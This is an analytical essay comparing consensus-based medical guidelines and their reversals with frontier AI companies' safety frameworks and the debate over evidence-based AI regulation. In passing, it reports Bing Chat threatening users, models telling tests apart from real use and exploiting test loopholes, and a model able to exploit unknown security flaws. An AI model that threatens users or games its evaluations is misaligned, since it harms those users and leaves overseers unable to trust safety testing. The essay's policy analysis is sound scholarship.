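# Medical reversals and what they imply for consensus-based frontier AI safety standards

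## How expert-consensus guidance is made in medicine and in frontier AI

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional or public body issues to clinicians, such as which patients to screen, which drug to try first, and when to operate. A panel of experts writes the guideline, relying on good studies where they exist. Where studies are few or weak, the panel recommends what its members can agree on, and the result is a consensus-based recommendation. Medicine has used such recommendations for decades, and researchers have since tested many of the practices that experts had agreed on. Some turned out to be no better than earlier practices or than doing less, a finding known as a medical reversal.

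Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published frontier AI safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its strongest models. These frameworks also rest largely on expert judgment, with less evidence to inform it than in medicine. There is almost no outcome data for them, meaning observations of the harm that a measure should prevent.

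### How a guideline panel works

A medical society or health agency picks a topic and appoints a panel, mostly specialists in the field. Better-run panels add a methodologist and some patients, and members declare their financial interests. The panel then breaks the topic into questions specific enough to look up in published studies, usually by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, it might narrow "How should doctors treat people after a heart attack?" to "In adults who have had a heart attack and whose heart still pumps normally, does a daily beta-blocker reduce deaths, compared with no beta-blocker?"

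The next step is to search for evidence. In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection criteria in advance, screen everything the search finds, judge how far bias could have distorted each study, and pool the results where the studies are similar enough. This is meant to stop panel members from citing only the studies they remember or like. Panels can instead have each expert draft a chapter from the literature they already know, which takes less work but can look much the same in print.

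The panel drafts recommendations and votes on them. Some panels talk until nobody objects. Others use the Delphi method, in which members rate a draft anonymously, see how their colleagues rated it, and rate it again. Recent European Society of Cardiology guidelines require at least 75% of voting members to support a recommendation. Voting measures agreement and adds no evidence, so a panel can unanimously support a recommendation that nobody has tested.

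Many guidelines print two labels beside each recommendation. The strength of a recommendation is how firmly the panel tells people to act. The certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true effect. Cardiology guidelines call these "class" and "level of evidence". Many other fields use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating certainty and moving from evidence to recommendations. Under GRADE, a panel can issue a strong recommendation on low or very low certainty evidence, which is called a discordant recommendation. This is sometimes sensible, since nobody needs a trial to know that one should press on a bleeding wound. But a clinician who sees only the word "recommended" cannot tell whether the advice is that obvious or an educated guess.

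### How much cardiology guidance rests on opinion

Cardiology should be as able as any field to base its guidelines on strong evidence, because it is a rich specialty that has long run large trials. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 76 guidelines from the main European and American heart societies, covering 2013 to 2024 and nearly 11,000 recommendations.

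| Label | Rough meaning | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class I | Do this | 5,338 | 48.9% |
| Class IIa | Probably do this | 3,132 | 28.7% |
| Class IIb | Possibly do this | 1,606 | 14.7% |
| Class III | Do not do this | 847 | 7.8% |
| Level A | Several randomised trials, or one large one | 1,535 | 14.1% |
| Level B | One randomised trial, or observational studies | 4,365 | 40.0% |
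| Level C | Expert opinion | 5,023 | 46.0% |

The panels put almost half of their recommendations in the strongest class (Class I), but only about one in seven had the best evidence (level A). Even if every level A recommendation were in Class I, about 3,800 of the 5,338 Class I recommendations (71%) would rest on weaker evidence. The share at level A barely changed in twelve years and was 16.2% in the 2024 guidelines. It varied by subject, falling to between 3% and 9% for heart rhythm disorders, congenital and valve disease, and general cardiology. About half of the European recommendations and just over a third of the American ones rested on expert opinion.

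Not all of the 46% is pure opinion, because the societies' definitions of level C also include small and retrospective studies. But Gomes and colleagues excluded documents that the societies label "expert consensus", along with any guideline of fewer than 20 recommendations. The share resting on opinion is probably higher across everything that heart societies publish.

They also scored how carefully the panels had worked, using the eight items on rigour in AGREE II, a standard checklist for guideline quality. The average was 29 points out of 56, with American guidelines averaging 36 and European ones 24. The evidence search accounted for nearly five of those twelve points of difference, more than any other item. Of the 29 American guidelines, 27 declared a systematic search, compared with 2 of the 47 European ones. Most of the remaining difference came from how the panels selected studies,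 appraised them and planned updates. Both American and European panels did well at weighing benefits against risks and linking each recommendation to its evidence, but badly at documenting outside review and setting out how they would update the guideline. The guidelines are influential despite these weaknesses, and a typical one is cited 681 times a year, according to Google Scholar.

### Trials, surrogates and reversals

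In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to an intervention or a comparison by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and treatment. When doctors and patients choose who gets a drug, the people who get it tend to differ from those who don't. They may be fitter, richer or better at taking pills on time. If they live longer, the cause may be the drug or one of these differences, and researchers can adjust statistically only for differences that someone measured. Randomised trials often need many patients, especially when the harm they aim to prevent is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group. For a fall from 1% to 0.8%, the same proportional benefit, they need about 35,000 in each group.

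Researchers can make a trial smaller or shorter by measuring a surrogate outcome, which changes sooner or more often than the outcome people care about. For example, they might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or heart rhythm instead of deaths. This can save years, but the results are misleading if the surrogate doesn't track the real outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because survivors with extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomised patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo.

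That was a medical reversal in the strict sense, in which a better study, usually a randomised trial, finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. Three other events resemble it. The first is the arrival of a better treatment. Newer acid-blocking drugs beat older ones for stomach ulcers, but the older drugs still worked, and the doctors who prescribed them had not been wrong. The second is a downgrade, in which a panel lowers the class or evidence level of a recommendation, perhaps because of a new trial or because new members read the old studies differently. The third is an omission, in which a recommendation does not appear in the next edition. The panel may have come to doubt it, moved it to another guideline, or decided that every doctor already knows it.

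These distinctions affect any estimate of how often experts are wrong. A researcher who counts every downgrade and omission as an error will report a higher rate than one who counts only reversals. A practice that nobody retests cannot be reversed, even if it is useless.

### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A framework is essentially a set of if-then rules: if a model has a given capability, the company must first have a given protection in place. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the broadest comparison of them and covers twelve companies.

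The company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to catastrophe. METR found that the most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. The company then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger protection. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Both thresholds depend heavily on how "meaningful" and "significantly" are interpreted.

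A few thresholds are closer to numerical. One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI research is whether the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Someone still has to judge what the normal rate would have been.

Next, the company has to find out whether a model has reached a risk threshold. It cannot wait for someone to build a weapon, so it runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. OpenAI describes its standard tests as measuring "proxies" for the risk, which makes them similar to surrogate outcomes in medicine. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company therefore also has human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, consults outsiders and uses more expensive third-party tests before making a "holistic judgment based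 on the totality of available evidence". It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what others could get the model to do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for the same uncertainty by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that a warning should come before a model reaches those levels. Google can lower the alert thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. It also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

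If a model has crossed a threshold, or if the company cannot rule that out, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove every other protection. Others limit what users can do, and include classifiers that block dangerous requests, vetting for people with a legitimate need, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. All twelve policies in METR's comparison had deployment safeguards of some kind and eleven had measures to secure the weights, but only eight had conditions for halting development.

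Companies increasingly use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google calls for one when a model reaches a critical capability level. OpenAI describes full safety cases for its training runs as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). Anthropic's current policy asks for "a strong argument" at each threshold because, the company says, it cannot specify in advance which tests or protections will be needed. For example, the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely".

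On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Meeting the threshold meant that Astra could, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and that it needed stronger safeguards.

### Who decides

A medical guideline panel writes for thousands of doctors, most of whom had no part in writing the guideline, whereas a frontier AI company writes its safety framework for itself and also judges whether it has followed it.

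At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of the company, hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if the company is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report both covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company.

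Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Outside experts have a smaller formal role, since the company "may" ask for their opinions but does not have to. The company has lately gone further than the framework requires. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

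Google added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called that section thin and criticised Google's continued reliance on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly argues that Anthropic's new reports make the company more transparent but still depend largely on self-reporting.

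These frameworks also have nothing quite like cardiology's second label, which grades the evidence. The central table of Anthropic's policy lists thresholds, the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, but not how good the evidence is that each measure works. Separating the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry is unusual. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", since a company that paused alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

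### Who publishes frameworks, and what the law requires

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) still calls its Preparedness Framework, in version 2 since April 2025, the foundation of its approach. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’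 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Those legal duties are recent. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk for each severe danger, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will also require large developers to publish safety protocols from 1 January 2027.

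These laws mostly let companies set their own safety standards. The California statute requires a developer to state its thresholds and follow its stated commitments, but lawmakers did not choose the thresholds or test the safeguards. The law therefore now gives force to the considered opinion of a few dozen people inside a few firms.

Cardiologists can find out that an expert panel was wrong by running a trial, but nobody can do a randomised test of whether an AI safeguard prevents a catastrophe. How much evidence, then, should anyone demand before experts' agreement on an AI safety measure becomes a standard that others must follow?

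## The case for requiring outcome evidence before consensus becomes a standard

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, and Adam Cifu, a physician at the University of Chicago, argued in 2011 that a new medical practice should not spread until its promoters have shown in good trials that it helps patients. Doctors had confidently adopted many treatments that turned out to be useless. "We were wrong all along," Cifu said of such treatments in UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion* (2015), an article about the book he and Prasad went on to write. Some AI researchers and investors similarly argue that lawmakers should not turn expert opinion about AI into binding rules until they have better evidence.

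### Prasad and Cifu's argument

A new practice usually starts with a plausible mechanism. Stable angina, or chest pain on exertion, occurs because narrowed arteries let too little blood through to the heart. A stent, a small mesh tube that props an artery open, ought to help, and cardiologists treated millions of patients this way. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that routine stenting was no better than starting with medical treatment. *The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013) describes many other overturned heart treatments that had sound physiological reasoning or observational studies behind them. Weak randomised trials can mislead too. In the lecture *How to Identify Low Value and Ineffective Medical Care*, Prasad lists trials that stopped early, took place at a single centre or measured a surrogate outcome.

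Practices then spread faster than anyone tests them. Doctors may have little else to offer a patient, and they often earn money from the new treatment. "We tend to begin these therapies without evidence but only a good story," Cifu told UChicago Medicine, adding that the story often comes from someone likely to profit. Once a treatment is selling, its developer has little reason to pay for a trial that might hurt sales. Independent researchers then have to show that the treatment doesn't work, even though nobody had established its benefit.

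By then the practice is hard to stop. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) reports that American stenting fell by 13% in the month after COURAGE appeared and was back to its earlier level by 2010. Supporters of stenting criticised the trial's size and its choice of patients. In 2012 a new trial, FAME 2, found that stents reduced the need for later procedures to reopen arteries, but found no difference in cardiac deaths, heart attacks or strokes. COURAGE had already found a similar benefit, with twelve stents needed to avoid one later procedure, compared with ten in FAME 2.

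Prasad and Cifu conclude that a treatment must be proven to work before doctors adopt it, and that whoever develops or profits from the treatment should supply the proof. If doctors adopt a useless treatment, patients receive it for as long as doctors believe in it, and for years after a trial shows it doesn't work. The public also loses trust in medicine.

A brain stent called Wingspan shows how this can work. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed its use because a single study, with no comparison group, suggested that it widened narrowed arteries in the brain. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the procedure outside a randomised trial, and kept this rule when the manufacturer objected. The trial's results were published in 2011. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the patients with stents had suffered a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of those on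 medical treatment. That is about one extra stroke or death for every eleven people treated with the stent. Only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then, and Prasad and Ioannidis credit Medicare's rule with protecting thousands more.

Waiting for evidence can also harm people. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* notes that if trials later support a cancer treatment, the patients who got it early were lucky, but if trials refute it, those patients bore the side effects and the bills and may have missed a better treatment. Prasad accepts that some reversals are unavoidable, but told WRVO (2018), a public radio station, that current rates are "far higher than the uncertainty of science and statistics" can explain. How strict the evidence requirement should be therefore depends partly on how often untested practices fail and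 partly on how much harm people suffer while they wait.

### How long refuted claims survive

Evidence also supports the claim that bad practices persist. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) followed the reputation of vitamin E. In 1993, two observational studies found about 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events among people who took it, and in 1996 a randomised trial of about 2,000 patients seemed to confirm this. But in 2000 a much-cited trial called HOPE found no benefit. Other trials found the same, and by 2004 a pooled analysis suggested that high doses slightly increased deaths.

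The researchers sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each was favourable to vitamin E.

| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Five years after HOPE, half of the articles still supported the original claim. Some defenders argued that the trials had used the wrong form of the vitamin, the wrong dose or patients who were already too ill. Any of these objections might be right, but Tatsioni and colleagues found so many that they suspected "a belief that is defended at all cost".

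A 1981 review suggested that beta-carotene prevented cancer, but trials in the mid-1990s found no benefit, and two of them found more lung cancer. In 2006, ten of the sixteen articles that cited the review were still favourable to its claim, and nine of those ten mentioned none of the contradicting trials. Similarly, two years after a large trial found evidence against an influential study's claim about oestrogen and dementia, 29 of 47 articles citing the study were favourable to the claim.

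These figures probably overstate how many doctors still believed the claims, since people often cite an old study because they agree with it. When Tatsioni and colleagues instead sampled 2005 articles that cited HOPE, only 21% were favourable to vitamin E. Medical opinion did change, though slowly and unevenly. Citations of the 1993 studies had fallen much faster than citations of other articles from the same journal and year, and practice guidelines did not recommend vitamin E supplements.

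Specialists changed their views most slowly. Across all three years, about 69% of the vitamin E articles in specialist journals were favourable, compared with 20% of those in general medical journals. This matters for consensus-based recommendations because specialists make up most of a typical guideline panel.

Precautions can be especially hard to drop. Hospitals often require staff to wear gowns and gloves around patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria. According to Prasad and Ioannidis, two trials that randomised whole intensive care units failed to support the practice, but it continued. One commentator argued that the decision should depend more on the likelihood of harm than on clear evidence of benefit. By that standard, a hospital would keep a useless precaution until someone showed that it was harmful.

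AI safety measures are precautions too, but how hard they are to remove depends on who imposes them. Companies often revise their own frameworks, so a poor safeguard need not last long. A legislature would find it much harder to undo a mistake.

### Calls for evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required frontier AI developers to write and follow safety commitments, but largely let them decide what to commit to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. During the dispute, academics, executives and politicians began calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, often as a criticism of the bill. The AI newsletter Transformer noted that many of them doubted AI could cause a catastrophe, and suggested that some wanted no regulation at all.

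Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley, made the academic case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that experts disagreed about which AI risks mattered, when they would arrive and who should deal with them. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. This resembles Prasad and Cifu's reasoning that a decision needs more proof when it is harder to reverse.

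Investors went further. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, welcomed the veto in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) and warned that hundreds of AI bills were still moving through state legislatures. The following August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) praised Washington's shift from talk of pausing AI to winning a race in *The State of American AI Policy*, and argued that people had wrongly treated openly released models as a danger like nuclear weapons.

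In a later podcast episode, a16z executives said that lawmakers should target harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development until they better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other tools. They argued that AI has no stable definition, so a law that describes the systems themselves will soon be outdated and full of loopholes. According to a16z, uncertainty about regulation also already discourages open releases and favours large companies over startups.

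### Waiting for evidence, or using rules to produce it

People who call for evidence-based AI policy can mean very different things. Casado and a16z are the clearest supporters of holding off on new rules for developers. They would punish people who use AI to do wrong, but their approach would deal with most harms after they happened, and no company would need a safety framework before releasing a model. Casado told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and said he hoped academics and technologists would lead the discussion instead.

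Bommasani wants governments to act now, with rules that produce the missing evidence. In July 2025, all seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement and three others published a paper in *Science* that made this case in detail. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group also warned that industries had used demands for evidence to block regulation, as tobacco companies did when they played up the uncertainty in inconclusive studies.

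Most of the group's proposals would reveal information that AI companies now keep private. Governments would encourage developers to let outsiders test models before release. The testers would disclose who paid them, how long they had and how much access they got, so that readers could judge how much to trust a reassuring result. Companies would have to tell the public more about their safety practices, and someone would collect reports of harm after release, as already happens in cybersecurity. The law would protect independent researchers who try in good faith to break a model's safeguards, because many companies' terms of service forbid such attempts.

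The group would also work on problems where the evidence is already good. For instance, much of the world's software is badly secured, and fixing it would help against both human and AI attackers.

Several of these scholars worked with Newsom on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). After the veto, California adopted Senate Bill 53, which largely fits their approach because it relies on disclosure.

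The 2024 statement also called for a "blueprint" that matched possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. Transformer pointed out that this was very close to the if-then rules in companies' frameworks. Such rules take effect only once there is evidence, but the evidence is of what a model can do, which should arrive before anyone gets hurt.

Medicare's handling of the Wingspan stent partly resembled Bommasani's approach. Medicare paid for the operation only within a trial, so each use it covered helped to show whether the device worked. Disclosure and incident reports are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and they reveal more about risks than about which safeguards prevent them. No one has shown that disclosure rules make AI safer, either. The best reason to adopt them anyway is that they are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, but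 that claim also rests on expert judgment.

Borrowing from medicine is also difficult because it is unclear who should carry the burden of proof. If the new practice is a mandatory safeguard, Prasad and Cifu's principle requires its supporters to show that it works. If it is the release of a more powerful model, the principle requires the developer, who will profit from the release, to show that the model is safe. Casado's position depends on the first reading, but advocates of strict AI regulation could just as well cite the second.

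### Parachutes and the limits of trials

Critics of strict evidence requirements often cite a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), in which Smith and Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They proposed that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. Their serious point was that common sense should sometimes be enough.

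Other researchers later ran a mock trial in which people jumped from aircraft with or without a parachute. The aircraft were parked on the ground, and the trial found no significant benefit from parachutes. As ENTtoday (2019) explains, when people already believe in a treatment, a trial may enrol only those who are at little risk without it.

Defenders of trials reply that very few treatments work as well as parachutes. A parachute cuts the risk of death from nearly 100% to about 1 in 100,000. Differences in age or wealth between jumpers couldn't explain a drop that large, but such differences between patients could easily explain a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of more than 80,000 comparisons of treatments that found only one with a reliably large effect on deaths.

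Hayes and colleagues also checked what happened to treatments that doctors had called parachutes. Of 822 articles citing the satire, 35 used it to defend a particular practice. Researchers had at least planned trials for 22 of these practices. Six had clear support from trials, five failed, five had mixed results and six had no results yet. One that failed was using stents to open narrowed kidney arteries, which two articles had defended as a parachute. Even for the five successes where Hayes and colleagues could calculate it, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit.

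The sample is small and leaves out any treatment so obviously effective that nobody bothers to defend it, and Prasad was one of the researchers. The study is still good evidence that doctors who call a treatment too obvious to test are often mistaken. Hayes and colleagues accept that some practices need no trial, such as having an intensive care unit in a hospital. Prasad and Cifu make a similar exception for exercise, telling researchers to stop studying whether it benefits healthy people because "We have reached consensus."

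The parachute analogy also fails for AI safeguards against catastrophe. Everyone knows what happens to people who fall from aircraft without a parachute, but nobody has seen how often AI would cause a catastrophe without a given safeguard. Researchers can test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, or whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but these tests measure only surrogate outcomes. Ideally, as Transformer says, there will never be evidence of the catastrophe itself. A strict demand for outcome data would therefore rule out even the safeguards that work.

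## The case for acting on expert judgment while evidence is missing

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a lack of evidence about AI risks is a reason to pass some kinds of regulation sooner. They agree with the people they criticise that policy needs evidence, but argue that it will take longer to arrive if lawmakers wait for strong evidence before passing any rules, including rules that make companies disclose what they know.

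### How the evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence understates AI's harms, partly because AI companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so outside researchers learned little.

Some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but the model often keeps subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with that group. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and others, who found that many harmlessness tests mostly tracked a model's general capability.

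Past evidence is especially weak on failures that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. Casper and colleagues think those successes made it easier to neglect warnings.

Other biases come from the researchers. Most of them work in a handful of countries, so they may overlook problems such as how models treat caste in India. Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 influential machine-learning papers and found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles. Many academics have also worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues raise this concern about the 2024 statement by Bommasani and others. Five of its seventeen signatories had unlisted ties to for-profit companies. They included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World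 Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. Members of a medical guideline panel would normally have to declare such interests.

Most of these biases would hide harm, but some probably exaggerate it. Safety testers try hard to bring out a model's worst behaviour, and people who study catastrophic risk depend on others taking that risk seriously. A bigger problem for the argument is that expert judgment comes from the same community as the evidence. If researchers' funding and background distort what they publish, those influences probably also distort what they believe.

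### Tobacco, fossil fuels and demands for proof

Like Bommasani's group, Casper and colleagues warn that industries use calls for more research to delay regulation. To show how familiar the language is, they print three quotations with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor at a 1965 hearing on tobacco told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, from a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, members of Congress wrote that current evidence did not justify a proposed precaution on AI.

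Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay. Green later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but a weaker reason to act without any. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted the link in 1964. The tobacco industry was disputing existing outcome data, whereas nobody has such data for AI catastrophes. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer precedent, because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

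Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right. A fair test would include precautions that backfired, such as doctors' advice to keep peanuts away from infants, which probably made peanut allergy more common. Prasad or Cifu could also have accurately applied the sentence about "reasonably positive evidence" to many medical treatments.

### Regulations that produce evidence

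Casper and colleagues' proposal depends little on this history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these usually cost less and supply the missing information.

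"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen regulatory goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would have to register their frontier models, describe the intended uses, assess the risks themselves and have an independent party do the same. They would also report how they plan to reduce the risks, monitor what happens after release, and document their security, computing power and procedures for shutting a model down. Authorities would see all of this, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and timely reports of incidents.

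The paperwork has to be compulsory because companies have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to put dangers in writing because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that investigates a hazard and records it can therefore end up worse off than one that did not investigate.

Casper and colleagues found that, in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen goals and partly met five. The United States and the United Kingdom each met only one, by having a government AI institute. No country they examined let courts compare developers' documents. California has since begun to require published frameworks.

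Companies might object that the rules are a burden, or that the information they disclose will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if lawmakers found the facts persuasive. The second reply is good, but the first works less well for small developers, who have made fewer promises and have fewer lawyers.

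The two academic camps are now close on process rules. Casper and colleagues called the milestones in the 2024 statement "unworkably vague", but the group's later proposals for outside testing, disclosure and incident reports overlap heavily with the fifteen goals. Substantive measures, such as mandatory filters, limits on release and pauses in training, are harder cases, and Casper and colleagues offer no rule for deciding when expert judgment is enough to justify one.

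### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, including both Casper and Bommasani, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations.

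Rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, show how early action can go wrong. Some governments use a training compute threshold to decide which models need closer oversight. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which does not count towards the threshold. Casper and colleagues had defended such thresholds for process rules, on the grounds that the worst outcome was some unnecessary paperwork. They were thinking of companies that a threshold catches by mistake, not dangerous models that it misses.

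Waiting is risky because AI models improve from month to month while major laws take years. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards rather than wait for a clear answer.

Waiting may not bring a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Waiting is also less useful than in medicine, where another five years usually brings more trials of the same drug, because the AI models will have changed by then.

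### When to adopt a measure and when to wait

A simple calculation can show where the two sides differ. Let *p* be the chance that a safeguard works, *L* the loss it would prevent if it does, and *C* its cost. If no better evidence is coming, one should adopt the safeguard when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The loss is an average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster counts as $10 million.

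Suppose a company is considering a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. The numbers here are invented. Experts think the filter has a 50% chance of working, in which case it would prevent $10 million of harm a month. It costs $4 million a month whether it works or not, and in twelve months a new generation of models will make it obsolete. The expected benefit is $5 million a month, so the expected net gain is $1 million a month, or $12 million over the year.

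Now suppose that a $2 million study could establish for certain whether the filter works. A company that waits for the result will pay for the filter only if the filter works. It has a 50% chance of gaining $6 million a month, so its expected gain is $3 million for each month left after the study. A three-month study leaves nine months, so waiting is worth $27 million minus the $2 million study, or $25 million. That is about twice the value of adopting the filter immediately and keeping it.

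The answer depends on how long the study takes. The last column shows a third option, in which the company adopts the filter at once, still runs the study, and drops the filter if it fails.

| Length of study | Adopt now and keep | Wait for the study | Adopt now, study, drop if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | $12m | $25m | $28m |
| 6 months | $12m | $16m | $22m |
| 9 months | $12m | $7m | $16m |
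| 12 months | $12m | −$2m | $10m |

Waiting beats adopting and keeping the filter only if the study takes less than about seven months. A twelve-month study is worthless, because the company gets the answer just as the filter becomes obsolete. In general, with a filter that lasts *T* months, a study that takes *s* months and costs *K*, and *L* and *C* as monthly amounts, waiting is better when

(*T* − *s*) × *p* × (*L* − *C*) − *K* > *T* × (*p* × *L* − *C*).

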